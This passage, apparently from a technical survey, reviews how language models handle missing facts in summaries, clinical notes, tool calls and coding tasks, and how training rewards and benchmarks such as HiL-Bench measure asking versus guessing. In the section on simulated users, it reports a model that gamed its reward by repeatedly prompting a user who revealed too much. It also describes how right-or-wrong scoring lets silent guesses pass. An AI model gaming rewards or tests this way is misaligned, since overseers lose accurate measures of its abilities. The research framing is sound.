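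The two sides of the debate mostly agree about examinations but disagree about plans. Even the judge that allowed inference had to reject "a procedure or test not mentioned" in the transcript. But it accepted the specialist referral because medical guidelines recommend it, whereas a note-writing prompt in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) treats plausible advice that nobody discussed as a fabrication, and specifically rules out follow-up appointments and referrals that the conversation doesn't mention.

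The stricter rule is better for plans. A plan records what the doctor decided, and often what they told the patient, so a colleague who reads about the referral may assume the patient knows to come back. The scribe can still suggest a referral to the doctor outside the note and add it to the plan if the doctor agrees.

### Summaries that draw on outside knowledge

Annotators also disagree about ordinary summaries, often because a sentence is true but the source alone doesn't support it. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, gave such sentences their own category, "Out-Dependent". If *D* is the document, *E* is knowledge about the world and *s* is the sentence, then

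*D* ⊭ *s*, but *D* ∪ *E* ⊨ *s*

Some summary sentences follow from the source document only when combined with outside knowledge. One article said that the golfer Jack Nicklaus had worn a green jacket, and its summary said that he had won the Masters Tournament. A golf fan would consider that fully supported, since the winner receives a green jacket. Another article described the shortlist in the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and its summary called it the 2014 shortlist.

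Two graduate students labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries written by several models. About 74% were faithful to the document, 15% unfaithful, 9% dependent on outside knowledge, and under 1% ambiguous. Many of the models added outside facts even though the prompt had told them to use only the text of the passage.

About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, and another 16% were ambiguous or depended on outside knowledge. Here too, the error rate depends on the counting rule. It is about 6% if outside knowledge is acceptable and could be as high as 22% if it isn't.

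The better rule depends on what the reader can check. Explaining a green jacket does little harm, and anyone can look up the year of a Booker shortlist. But if the model adds a year, a correct one looks the same in the summary as a wrong one, so a careful summarizer would write "the 2014 prize (year not given in the article)" or leave the year out. There is less scope for adding outside facts to private records, since general knowledge can't supply a patient's name.

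Sometimes the summary itself creates the uncertainty. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a summary that says Angela Merkel spoke "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". This could mean that Trump had commented on both subjects, which the article doesn't say, or that Brexit was a separate event. Koupaee and colleagues want evaluators to identify such sentences before judging whether they are faithful. A writer can avoid the ambiguity by changing the order to "after Brexit and Donald Trump's comments on climate change".

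### One telephone call, three notes

Suppose a scribe with no access to patient records drafts a note from a recorded phone call. The patient says, "My throat's been really sore since yesterday." The doctor asks about allergies, but the answer is inaudible. Then the doctor says, "I can't look at it over the phone, but you don't need antibiotics. Take paracetamol, and ring back if it's no better by Friday." Nobody mentions the patient's sex or names an illness. The clinic uploaded the recording on August 10, but the scribe doesn't know when the call took place.

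| Part of the note | Silent default | Flagged inference | "Not stated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Woman with a sore throat | Patient, assumed to be a woman, with a sore throat | Patient, sex not stated, with a sore throat |
| Onset | August 9 | August 9, assuming the call was on August 10 | The day before the call; date of call not stated |
| Allergies | None known | Probably none; the answer was inaudible | Not stated; the answer was inaudible |
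| Examination | Throat red, tonsils normal | Throat probably red, judging from the symptoms | Not done; telephone call |
| Diagnosis | Viral throat infection | Probable viral infection, inferred from the advice against antibiotics | Not stated |

The plan would be the same in every version, because the doctor stated it. The note with silent defaults reads most like a finished record, but the call doesn't establish any of the five entries.

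Flagging a guess works well for the diagnosis, since the doctor can quickly confirm it. It doesn't work for the examination, because even a labelled guess doesn't belong under a heading for findings. "Probably none" is also a poor entry for allergies. Most people have no drug allergies, so it is likely to be true, but it gives the next doctor no information about this patient and may discourage them from asking.

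The best note uses a different response for each gap:

> Patient reports a very sore throat since the day before the call.
> **Allergies:** asked, but the answer was inaudible.
> **Examination:** none (telephone call).
> **Assessment:** probable viral infection, inferred from the advice against antibiotics. Doctor to confirm.
> **Plan:** paracetamol, no antibiotics. Patient to call back if no better by Friday.

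"Patient" avoids a guess without losing any information here, and "the day before the call" can be replaced with a date once someone adds the date of the call. The entries for allergies and examination are more useful than "not stated" because they show why the information is missing. If the answer was inaudible, the doctor may remember it. If the doctor never asked, someone has to contact the patient. If the doctor couldn't examine the patient, there is no finding to recover.

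### Too many "not stated" entries

A note that marks every gap can become hard to use. The emergency doctors in a study by Berdahl and colleagues typically recorded asking about symptoms in 14 body systems, while the audio recordings typically supported five. An accurate note with the same headings would have about nine entries marked "not asked". Most wouldn't matter for a patient with a sprained ankle, and a doctor skimming them could easily miss the one about allergies.

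An AI system should write "not stated" only if readers might otherwise assume a value that could affect what they do. This applies to allergies in almost any medical note. A single line, such as "Other systems not discussed", can cover the rest. If a template requires a separate entry for each body system, the clinic should change the template.

Omitting a heading makes mistakes harder to catch, even for software. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion study to the audit, had AI judges score pairs of notes that differed in one fact. The judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when it contained an added or altered fact, depending on the judge's design, but in only 50% to 63% when it lacked a fact. Guessing would give 50%. An entry such as "Allergies: not stated" at least gives a judge a claim to compare with the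 transcript, although the study didn't test such entries.

"Not stated" can also be untrue, or can send the doctor looking for something the system could have found. Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, compared AI drafts from 3,000 real visits with the doctors' own notes. A language model sorted the facts missing from the drafts by cause:

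| Why the draft lacked the fact | Share | How a scribe could get it |
|---|---|---|
| It was only in the patient's chart | 32.9% | Look it up |
| The doctor saw or measured it but didn't say it aloud | 32.0% | Ask the doctor |
| It was in the transcript, but the model left it out | 14.9% | Reread the transcript |
| The speakers implied it or referred to it vaguely | 11.2% | Ask the doctor |
| Other causes, such as everyday wording or transcription errors | 9.0% | Depends on the cause |

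A scribe that wrote "not stated" for all of these would be wrong about the 14.9% that someone had said. For the 32.9% that were in the chart, it would create work that a search could have avoided.

Cohen and colleagues then let a model ask up to five short questions about each draft. A simulated doctor, which could see the finished note, answered in at most five words. The share of facts from the doctors' notes that appeared in the drafts rose only from 46.9% to 48.8%. The model could stop whenever it saw nothing worth asking. Judging by the totals, it averaged about one question per visit, so most of the gaps remained.

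Asking questions helped more with billing codes, where accuracy rose from 31.4 to 44.3 out of 100. But across both tasks, about 9% of the questions made the result worse. In 39% of these cases, the model had asked about something already settled. In 40%, the answer added nothing, but the model rewrote the text anyway and introduced an error. A scribe should leave its draft unchanged when the doctor replies "I don't know".

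The researchers didn't measure how long the questions would take a real doctor to answer. At three questions per patient, a doctor who saw 30 patients in a day would have 90. For the call about the sore throat, the scribe needs to ask only about the inaudible answer on allergies. The doctor can confirm the diagnosis while reading the note, and the software should prevent them from signing the note until they have confirmed it.

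## Training a model to handle missing facts

Software checks, like the one that stops a doctor signing an unconfirmed note, work around a model's tendency to guess. Developers can also try to train the tendency away. Most research on this has focused on teaching models to ask questions, with much less on teaching them to flag missing facts, hedge or leave a blank.

### Why ordinary training teaches guessing

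After a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it in two more stages. In fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example conversations. In preference training, it learns to write the kind of reply that people, or a model standing in for them, prefer.

Questions are uncommon in the data for both stages. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, searched two collections used to train open models. In UltraChat, a set of example conversations, the assistant asked a question in 11.83% of samples. In UltraFeedback, a set of ranked replies, 18.35% of the rejected replies contained a question, compared with 13.77% of the preferred ones. Clarifying questions must be rarer still, since these counts also include offers such as "Would you like to know more?"

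The researchers then tested the effect of each training stage. They took conversations in which one person gave another emotional support, had models write the supporter's next message at each turn, and measured how often a model clarified, followed up or acknowledged at the same points as the human supporter. They saved ten versions of Mistral 7B during each stage. Fine-tuning on examples had no consistent effect on agreement with the human supporter. Preference training steadily reduced it, with a correlation of −0.78 between the amount of training and agreement on clarifying questions. The evidence against preference training is therefore stronger than the evidence against fine-tuning, though the shortage of questions in the examples may explain why fine-tuning didn't teach the model to ask.

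Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest why preference data favour guesses. Raters usually see only the conversation so far and a choice of next replies. They never see the better answer that a question would have led to, so the question looks like a delay compared with a guess that looks like a finished answer. Zhang and colleagues call this explanation speculation, but it fits the UltraFeedback figures.

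Tests add a third incentive. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that when a test marks answers only as right or wrong, a guess with a probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A model tuned to do well on such tests therefore learns to guess. Their argument concerns facts the model doesn't know, such as a stranger's birthday, but the same arithmetic applies to facts the user left out. If a hidden test expects a program to keep the earliest of two duplicate customer records, a model that guesses which one to keep may pass, while one that asks the user always fails. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight well-known benchmarks, including MATH and SWE-bench, that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

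### Making training examples by deleting details

A developer can easily make training examples with missing facts by taking a complete request, deleting a detail the task needs, and adding the question that would recover it. The deleted text supplies the user's reply, and the original request shows what the final result should be.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, created training questions from GitHub software issues. The model DeepSeek-V3 removed information from each issue, compared the shortened version with the full one to list what was missing, and turned the gaps into questions. The researchers then discarded any question that mentioned something found only in the full issue, because such questions would have taught the model they were training to ask about functions and files it had no way of knowing existed.

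In *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments*, Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026) get similar data without deleting anything. They have a model write a request that lacks a value the tool requires, then a question asking for that value. In their example, a user asks for the monthly payment on a $35,000 car at 5.2% annual interest. The assistant asks for the down payment and the length of the loan. The user answers $8,000 and 60 months, and the assistant calls a payment calculator with all four values. By the standard loan formula, the payment is about $512 a month, compared with $664 if the model had assumed no down payment instead of asking.

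The complete version of the request has to be in the training data too:

| Request | What the model should learn to do |
|---|---|
| "What's the monthly payment on a $35,000 car at 5.2%, with $8,000 down, over 60 months?" | Call the calculator |
| "What's the monthly payment on a $35,000 car at 5.2%?" | Ask for the down payment and the length of the loan |

If every loan request in the training data led to a question, the model could imitate the data perfectly by asking whenever someone mentioned a loan. If the data also includes loan requests that need no question, the model has to check which details each request contains. *AgentAsk* (2025), which trains a small model to ask questions within teams of agents, includes the label "NONE" for cases that need no question. Microsoft trained its Fara-1.5 models on a mix in which 29% of the runs contained no question.

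Deletion doesn't quite reproduce what people leave out. People tend to omit things that seem obvious to them or that they haven't thought about, while a program may delete the price of the car. The user in a deletion example also always knows the missing fact.

### Rewarding a reply for the conversation that follows

Imitating questions teaches a model what a good question looks like, but not necessarily when to ask one. Reinforcement learning and related methods have the model generate several replies and make the higher-scoring ones more likely, so what the model learns depends on how the developer scores a question.

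Zhang and colleagues score it by what happens next. They used factual questions to which several annotators had given different answers, and treated each answer as what one user wanted. The method works like this:

1. A model proposes some clarifying questions and a direct answer.
2. Simulated users, one for each expected answer, reply to every question.
3. The model answers each user.
4. Each question scores the share of users who got the answer they expected. The direct answer scores the share of users it would have satisfied. If there is a tie, the direct answer wins.

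For the meeting with Priya, suppose two of three users mean the main office and one means the branch. Booking the main office scores 0.67. Asking "Which office?" scores 1, because the model can then satisfy all three. Asking how long the meeting will last also scores 0.67, because the model still has to guess the office, and booking directly is preferred when the scores are tied.

The table shows how well the final answers matched what users wanted, on a scale from 0 to 100 (F1).

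| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, fine-tuned on examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, then trained on ratings of single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, then trained on later answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, fine-tuned on examples | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Chooses whether to ask, then trained on later answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

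Looking ahead clearly produced better questions than rating single replies did, but it worked less well for deciding when to ask. The last system asked about 56% to 61% of the time and lost most of the benefit of always asking. For Llama 2, its choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, while asking at random at the same rate would have matched 52.1% of the time.

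Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look further ahead and cover longer tasks. A simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply, and the reward is the average over several continuations of

task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

Tokens are the pieces of text that the user must read and write, λ sets the penalty for them, and another language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. One simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model assumed that the user also wanted lowercase text with common words removed, and its final program was wrong. The trained model asked about such choices first, and its program was correct. A judge that saw only the first reply rated the guess higher, while the reward based on later turns was much higher for the question.

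The paper compares CollabLLM with its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, which was prompted to ask questions. The version of CollabLLM with the best overall results raised accuracy on maths problems from 12.5% to 16.5% and the share of programs that passed their tests from 11.0% to 13.0%. Edited documents matched their targets slightly better, with a BLEU score of 36.8 instead of 35.0. The paper reports an average gain of 18.5%, which is relative to low starting scores.

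More persuasive evidence comes from a study in which 201 paid participants each wrote a document with an assistant. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. It was also 15.6% faster than the prompted version, which often asked unnecessary questions.

### Rewarding a reduction in uncertainty

Simulating the rest of a conversation takes a lot of computation. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, score a question as soon as the user has answered it. They write out the user's full goal, *G*, which the agent can't see, and measure how much more likely the model finds that text after the exchange:

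reward = (1/*L*) log *P*(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*) − (1/*L*) log *P*(*G* | *x*)

Here *x* is the conversation so far, *Q* the question, *A* the answer, and *L* the length of the goal in tokens. If the model doesn't ask, the two terms are equal and the reward is zero.

In one example, a customer wants to exchange black trainers in size 6 for grey leather ones in size 10 and pay with a particular gift card. The agent already has information about the trainers but not the gift card.

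| What the model asks | Average log probability of the goal | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3.26 | 0 |
| Whether the customer still wants the grey leather trainers | −3.32 | −0.05 |
| How the customer wants to pay | −2.62 | 0.65 |

In the last case, the typical probability of each token in the goal rises from 3.8% to 7.3%. The first question scores worse than staying silent because it only gets the customer to repeat a request.

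The reward measures how much information a question recovers, regardless of its importance. A long gift card number takes up many tokens, so recovering it can raise the score more than learning whether someone has a nut allergy, which may take up only a few. The method also requires the true goal. *CLAIM* (2026), which uses a similar idea to select training examples, avoids this requirement by sampling the model's answers before and after a question and measuring how much their spread (entropy) falls. But if every sample assumes the same default, there is no spread to reduce, so even the right question scores zero.

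Deng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to ask questions on behalf of a separate agent. The training tasks came from the retail part of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service, and the tests included airline tasks as well. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, the results were:

| Who asks the questions | Tasks completed | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15.4% | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 14.9% | 4.2 |
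| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on a judge's ratings of its questions | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on the reduction in uncertainty | 17.8% | 1.3 |
| Nobody, but the user states the full goal at the start | 18.0% | 0 |

These differences amount to only a few tasks, since there were 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. However, the trained model helped all five agents tested, raising average success from 23.6% to 27.3%. The gain was larger on the unfamiliar airline tasks (5.4 points) than on retail (1.4 points). The third row shows the risk of having a judge score questions on quality alone. That model matched the best one on retail tasks but completed only 8% of the airline tasks, compared with 14.3% when nobody asked questions.

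### Rewarding questions that matter and that users can answer

Vijayvargiya and colleagues designed a reward that accounts for how important the missing information is. They first removed different kinds of information from software issues and gave 700 of the shortened issues to a coding agent, which resolved 23.7%, compared with 43.8% of the full versions. They then used Shapley values, which divide credit among several causes, to estimate how much each kind of information contributed to success. Error messages and other signs of what went wrong contributed most (0.183), followed by details of how to write the fix (0.098). A description of the correct behaviour ranked fifth of the six kinds (0.057), behind software versions and the steps that reproduce the problem. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this order is only a rough guide.

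The researchers also argue that the most valuable information isn't what people most often leave out, but the paper contradicts itself. In the text, the correct behaviour is missing from 65% of incomplete issues and error information from 33%, but the table reverses these figures. If the table is right, the most useful kind of information is also the one most often missing. The reward works either way because it relies on the contribution scores.

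It is the average of four scores for a set of questions:

| Score | What it measures | A question that lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Not redundant | The share of questions that the issue doesn't already answer | "What exit code does the build return?", when the issue says the build fails with exit code 1 |
| Diverse | The share of questions that aren't close copies of others | A request for version numbers that would fit any issue |
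| Answerable | The share of questions that the full issue answers | "What is the internal execution order of the middleware stack?" |
| Relevant | How much the requested kinds of information contributed to success | A request for an external document, when the error message is missing |

A set of questions that fails one check gets no credit for the later ones. Otherwise, the model could score well on answerability by asking for information already in the issue.

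They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, in this way and let it question a simulated user once before a separate coding agent began work. On 250 issues, the results were:

| Who asks the questions | Issues resolved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI, fine-tuned on examples only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
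| CLARITI, trained without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI, trained without the relevance score | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| Nobody, with the full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI succeeded on only three more issues than GPT-5, so it is fairer to say that it did as well while asking 41% fewer questions. It recovered three-quarters of the success lost to missing information. It could also ask nothing when none of its candidate questions was good, as it did on one issue where GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer.

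Most of the gain came from the reward, since fine-tuning on examples barely helped. Answerability mattered most, but only 37% of CLARITI's questions had an answer in the full issue, about the same share as for GPT-5. A real user might be able to answer some of the others, because people know more about a problem than they write down.

### Asking in the middle of reasoning

Many models now reason at length before they reply, and a missing fact can misdirect all of that reasoning. Given a maths problem with a missing condition, one model assumed a condition, reasoned for nearly 2,000 tokens and solved a different problem from the user's. In *Reasoning While Asking*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train models to stop partway through their reasoning and ask the user a question.

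Their training data come from existing reasoning. For each step, they calculate how unsure the model was of the words it wrote, and at the most uncertain steps GPT-4o-mini inserts a question and a user's reply. A model fine-tuned on these examples then practises with a simulated user. It earns nothing if its final answer is wrong. If the answer is right, the reward is

*S* + *S* × *E* × *H*

The second term applies only if the model asked at least one question. *S* is a fixed score, and *H* is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how helpful the questions were. *E* falls as the number of questions, *n*, rises. With a limit of five questions, *E* = (5 − *n*)/4, so one question gives 1, two give 0.75 and five give 0.

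Chen and colleagues say that this teaches the model to answer clear requests directly. But under the formula, the reward for a correct answer is *S* without a question and 1.5*S* after one question rated 0.5. The model therefore gets a higher reward for asking whenever the judge rates the question above zero, even if it already had what it needed.

The method still worked well on tasks that began with vague requests. The best baseline for maths and code was Qwen2.5-Math-7B prompted to ask questions, and for documents it was CollabLLM.

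| Task | Best baseline | Trained without a user | Trained with a simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (accuracy) | 22.9% | 20.8% | 32.7% |
| Code (programs that pass) | 19.7% | 10.9% | 22.9% |
| Documents (BLEU) | 28.0 | 41.05 | 41.36 |

The paper's abstract presents the scores in the last column as improvements, but the actual improvements are 9.8 points, 3.2 points and 13.36 BLEU. For documents, nearly all of the improvement came without a user to question, so asking questions can't explain it. For maths, asking questions made a large difference, but only after the practice stage. Fine-tuning on the inserted questions alone lowered accuracy with a simulated user from the original model's 15.2% to 9.7%.

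Eight members of the research group also compared the models on school maths problems with a missing condition, without knowing which model was which. They preferred the trained model in 52% of comparisons and the original reasoning model in 20%. This is encouraging, but eight colleagues' preferences on maths problems are weak evidence of how ordinary users would react.

### Asking too much and stopping too soon

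Two of these models were also tested on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short texts in which people had marked the ambiguous ones:

| Model | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 27.7% |
| Chen and colleagues' model | 49.5% | 29.5% |

Training roughly tripled the rates of both useful and needless questions. If ten out of 100 requests were ambiguous, CollabLLM would ask about five of those ten and 25 of the 90 clear ones. One participant in its user study complained of having to repeat information.

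The likely cause is that training penalizes these models very little for asking. Zhang and colleagues penalize a question only when there is a tie. CollabLLM penalizes the length of the text, so a short question adds almost no penalty even if it interrupts someone for three minutes. Chen and colleagues give a bonus for the first question. When they removed the part of the reward that discourages extra questions, the average number of turns rose from 1.80 to 2.63. When they rewarded only brevity, accuracy fell to 25.1% because the model committed to an answer too early.

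Prompting has the same problem. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask follow-up questions, the share of its messages that did so rose from 11% to 42%, compared with 28% for the human supporters. The timing of its questions improved only slightly.

Training can also lead a model to ask too few questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) removed a known number of details, *k*, from each request. Trained models asked better questions, but they stopped early when they could decide when to stop. When tested with patient simulated users, a model trained on patient users got 1.86 fewer answers than when it had to ask *k* questions, and a model trained on impatient users got 4.78 fewer. The patience of the users in training therefore influences how persistent a model becomes, and developers should choose it to suit the product.

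### Simulated users who know too much

A simulated user has access to the full request and is usually helpful, which makes it easy to exploit. In early experiments, Deng and colleagues used τ-bench's standard simulated user. Their model soon learned to keep asking "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" because the user revealed the next part of the goal each time. The model earned high rewards without learning anything about what was missing. The researchers replaced the user with a strict one that answers such questions with "No, that's all" and gives information only in reply to specific, relevant questions.

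The same weakness may partly explain other results. Chen and colleagues report that their model's accuracy on trivia questions rose from 26% to 46% when a stronger model played the user, and present this as evidence that their model detects gaps in its information. But the stronger model could answer 81% of these questions by itself, so it may have supplied facts that people who ask trivia questions seldom know.

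Zhang and colleagues found that asking also helped with unambiguous questions, where Llama 3's score rose from 31.2 to 42.9. They conclude that clarifying questions help a model find the right answer in general. However, their simulated user could see the expected answer. They removed replies that contained it, but the remaining replies could still give strong hints.

A model can also learn the habits of a particular judge. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), the same model plays the user and scores the replies in both training and testing, so a higher score might reflect better questions or only familiarity with that judge. Vijayvargiya and colleagues reduced this risk by using Qwen3-32B as the judge in training and GPT-5 in testing.

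### Training the other responses

None of the three reward designs explicitly rewards a model for flagging an assumption, hedging or leaving a blank. Zhang and colleagues leave for future work the options of giving several answers or declining to answer. A model that has learned only to answer or ask is poorly prepared for a non-interactive setting, where no one will read its question.

In principle, a reward based on the later conversation could teach a model to flag its assumptions. If the model writes "This assumes no down payment", a simulated user can correct the assumption in the next turn if it is wrong, and the conversation ends well. The simulated user would have to miss some flags, as people do, or the model would learn to flag a guess when it should ask.

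The evidence is better for training translation models to hedge or offer alternatives. Prompting the Polish model Bielik-11B to write inclusive forms had almost no effect, but it learned to write them when trained on rewritten texts. Apple's translation model learned to offer a choice of gender for about nine in ten of the Spanish sentences that needed one. In both cases, the developers had thousands of examples of the response they wanted. The same approach seems likely to work for flagging assumptions in code or writing "not stated" in a medical note, but these results don't show that it would.

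Research on declining to answer has limited relevance here. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) deals with short factual answers, where the model lacks knowledge it could have had. When the input omits a fact the task needs, refusing the whole task is rarely the best response.

A model's internal state might help developers decide which values to flag. In *Getting the Parameters Right*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read that state just before the model writes a value in a tool call and predict whether the value will be correct. Given one correct and one incorrect value, the probe scored the correct one higher 98.6% of the time, compared with 91.4% for the probability the model assigned to its own words. The researchers used the probe to choose better training examples and calls. Developers could also try using low scores to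 decide where a training example needs a flag or a question. But the probe works less well outside the domain it was trained on, and nobody has shown that it recognises a value the user never gave.

### A training recipe

These studies suggest a way to train all the responses together, although nobody has yet tested the whole combination. It starts with complete requests and makes several versions of each, labelled with the right response. For the car loan, they could be:

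| Version | Right response |
|---|---|
| Complete request | Calculate the payment without asking |
| Down payment deleted, but stated earlier in the conversation | Use the earlier figure without asking |
| Colour of the car deleted | Calculate the payment without asking |
| Down payment deleted, user available | Ask for it |
| Length of the loan deleted because the user hasn't decided | Give alternatives: $624 a month over 48 months, $512 over 60 or $437 over 72 |
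| Down payment deleted, nobody available, but a person will read the result | Answer $664 and flag the assumption of no down payment |
| Down payment deleted, and only a program will read the result | Return an error that names the missing value |

The first three versions discourage the model from asking unnecessary questions. The last two have the same gap but different labels, so the model has to learn to use the setting as well as the request. The versions should appear in training in about the same proportions as in the product, because a model trained on data where half the requests have gaps will respond as if half of all requests do.

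Fine-tuning on these examples comes first and teaches the model the form of each response. More training should follow, because fine-tuning achieved little for CLARITI and harmed Chen and colleagues' model. In the next stage, the model practises with simulated users, and its reward is reduced by the minutes that the cost model assigns to its questions, flags and uncorrected mistakes. For the meeting with Priya, the deduction is three minutes for a question, 0.2 minutes for a flag, and 60 minutes for an uncorrected mistake about the office. The simulated users should answer only specific questions, overlook some flags, and sometimes say that they don't know.

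These time penalties can still reward lucky guesses. If the simulated users nearly always mean the main office, a silent default wastes less time on average than a flag, so the model learns not to flag, even if real users mean the branch far more often. The reward should therefore include a penalty for stating a missing fact without a flag, even if the value turns out to be right. A penalty of five minutes would far exceed the time a flag takes, so the model would learn to flag. The penalty shouldn't apply to trivial facts, such as whether "three" means the afternoon, or the model will learn to flag everything.

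Deletion makes this penalty easier to apply because the developer knows which fact is missing from each example. A judge only has to check whether the output states that fact and whether it is flagged. This is a much narrower task than searching a whole medical note for invented facts, where changing the judge's instructions can triple the error rate.

Finally, the developer should keep some domains out of training. For example, the developer might train a model on loans, bookings and code, then test it on insurance claims with a different model playing the user. Results on Deng and colleagues' airline tasks and Vijayvargiya and colleagues' unfamiliar code projects show that better questioning can carry over to new material. The developer should check separately whether flagging and leaving blanks also carry over, because a model could learn to flag a missing down payment and still invent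 a policy number.

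## Testing how a model handles missing facts

The basic test is a pair of tasks, one complete and one with a fact removed. For example, to find out whether a model that flags a missing down payment still invents policy numbers, a developer needs insurance tasks without the policy number and the same tasks with it. The complete tasks are necessary because a model that asked about everything would do perfectly on the incomplete ones. For each task, the developer records whether the result was right and which type of response the model gave.

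Suppose three models take a test of 100 pairs. All three do the work perfectly once they have the facts, and a simulated user answers their questions. In 80 of the 100 incomplete tasks, the obvious default happens to be right.

| Model | Correct results out of 200 | Complete tasks where it asked | Incomplete tasks where it asked | Pairs handled well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
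| Never asks | 180 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks only when a fact is missing | 200 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The model that always asks ties with the best one on results alone, and the model that never asks is only 10 percentage points behind. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* points out that when a test scores only results, an agent that silently guesses can do as well as one that would have asked. EA-Bench showed that models succeed fairly often without the necessary facts.

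A model is more likely to pass by luck when it gets several attempts. Many tests count a task as passed if any of three attempts succeeds. If a missing fact has two equally likely values and the model picks one at random each time, at least one of its three guesses will be right 87.5% of the time. A model that always assumes the same value will pass every time or never, depending on which value the test counts as correct. Test designers should therefore vary the correct value. For example, if a text to be translated doesn't give a nurse's gender, the nurse should be a man in half the test cases.

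### HiL-Bench: obstacles that appear during the work

Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, tried to make lucky guesses almost impossible. They took 150 coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 questions from BIRD, which a model answers by querying a database in SQL. Annotators put three to five obstacles in each task, 1,131 in all. Of these, 42% were missing values, 36% requests with several possible meanings, and 22% contradictions. For example, one question asks about "quick pit stops" without saying how short a stop must be to count as quick.

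The annotators had to choose facts that an agent couldn't guess, such as an exact colour code or a timeout in milliseconds. They could not use anything with a common default, such as three retries. The researchers kept a task only if models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model passed about 90% of the time when given all the answers. This limits how often models pass by lucky guessing, but it also means the test can't show whether a model chooses sensible defaults for facts that are easy to guess.

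Many of the obstacles become visible only after the agent has started. An agent may not realise that "quick" is undefined until it looks through the database. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 63% of the obstacles in the SQL tasks when it had access to the database, but 11% when it did not. Listing the missing facts before starting is useful, but on tasks like these an agent has to keep looking for gaps as it works.

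Agents ask questions through a tool. A language model compares each question with the list of obstacles and returns either the exact answer or the words "irrelevant question". The score, Ask-F1, combines two measures:

precision = questions that target an obstacle / all questions asked

recall = obstacles the agent asked about / all obstacles

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

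Suppose there are ten obstacles and an agent asks eight questions, six of which each target a different obstacle. Its precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and its recall is 6/10 = 0.60, so its Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.90/1.35 = 0.67. The harmonic mean stays low if either measure is low. An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five obstacles has a recall of 0.80 but a precision of only 0.08. The ordinary average of these is 0.44, while Ask-F1 is 0.145. One weakness of Ask-F1 is that two questions about the same obstacle both count towards precision, so repeating a good question does not lower an agent's score.

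The table shows the results. A task counts as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Tasks | Passed with all facts | Passed when it had to ask | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SQL | 91% | 38% | 61.8% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | SQL | 89% | 34% | 47.0% | 60.0% | 52.7% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | SQL | 86% | 17% | 38.0% | 23.0% | 28.7% |
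| GPT-5.3-Codex | SQL | 87% | 5% | 25.0% | 15.0% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Code | 69% | 12% | 27.7% | 35.8% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Code | 88% | 7% | 56.6% | 38.2% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | Code | 64% | 2% | 60.6% | 30.8% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Code | 72% | 3% | 69.2% | 25.5% | 35.7% |

(The Ask-F1 scores for code are a little lower than the formula gives for the printed precision and recall, perhaps because the researchers averaged scores over tasks.)

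An agent has to resolve every obstacle to pass, so the models look worse when judged by their pass rates than by their questions. An agent with a 62% chance of finding each of four obstacles has only a 15% chance of finding all four in one attempt, if the chances are independent. Over three attempts, it has a 38% chance of finding all four at least once, which is also Claude's pass rate on SQL. A small improvement in recall could therefore raise the pass rate a lot.

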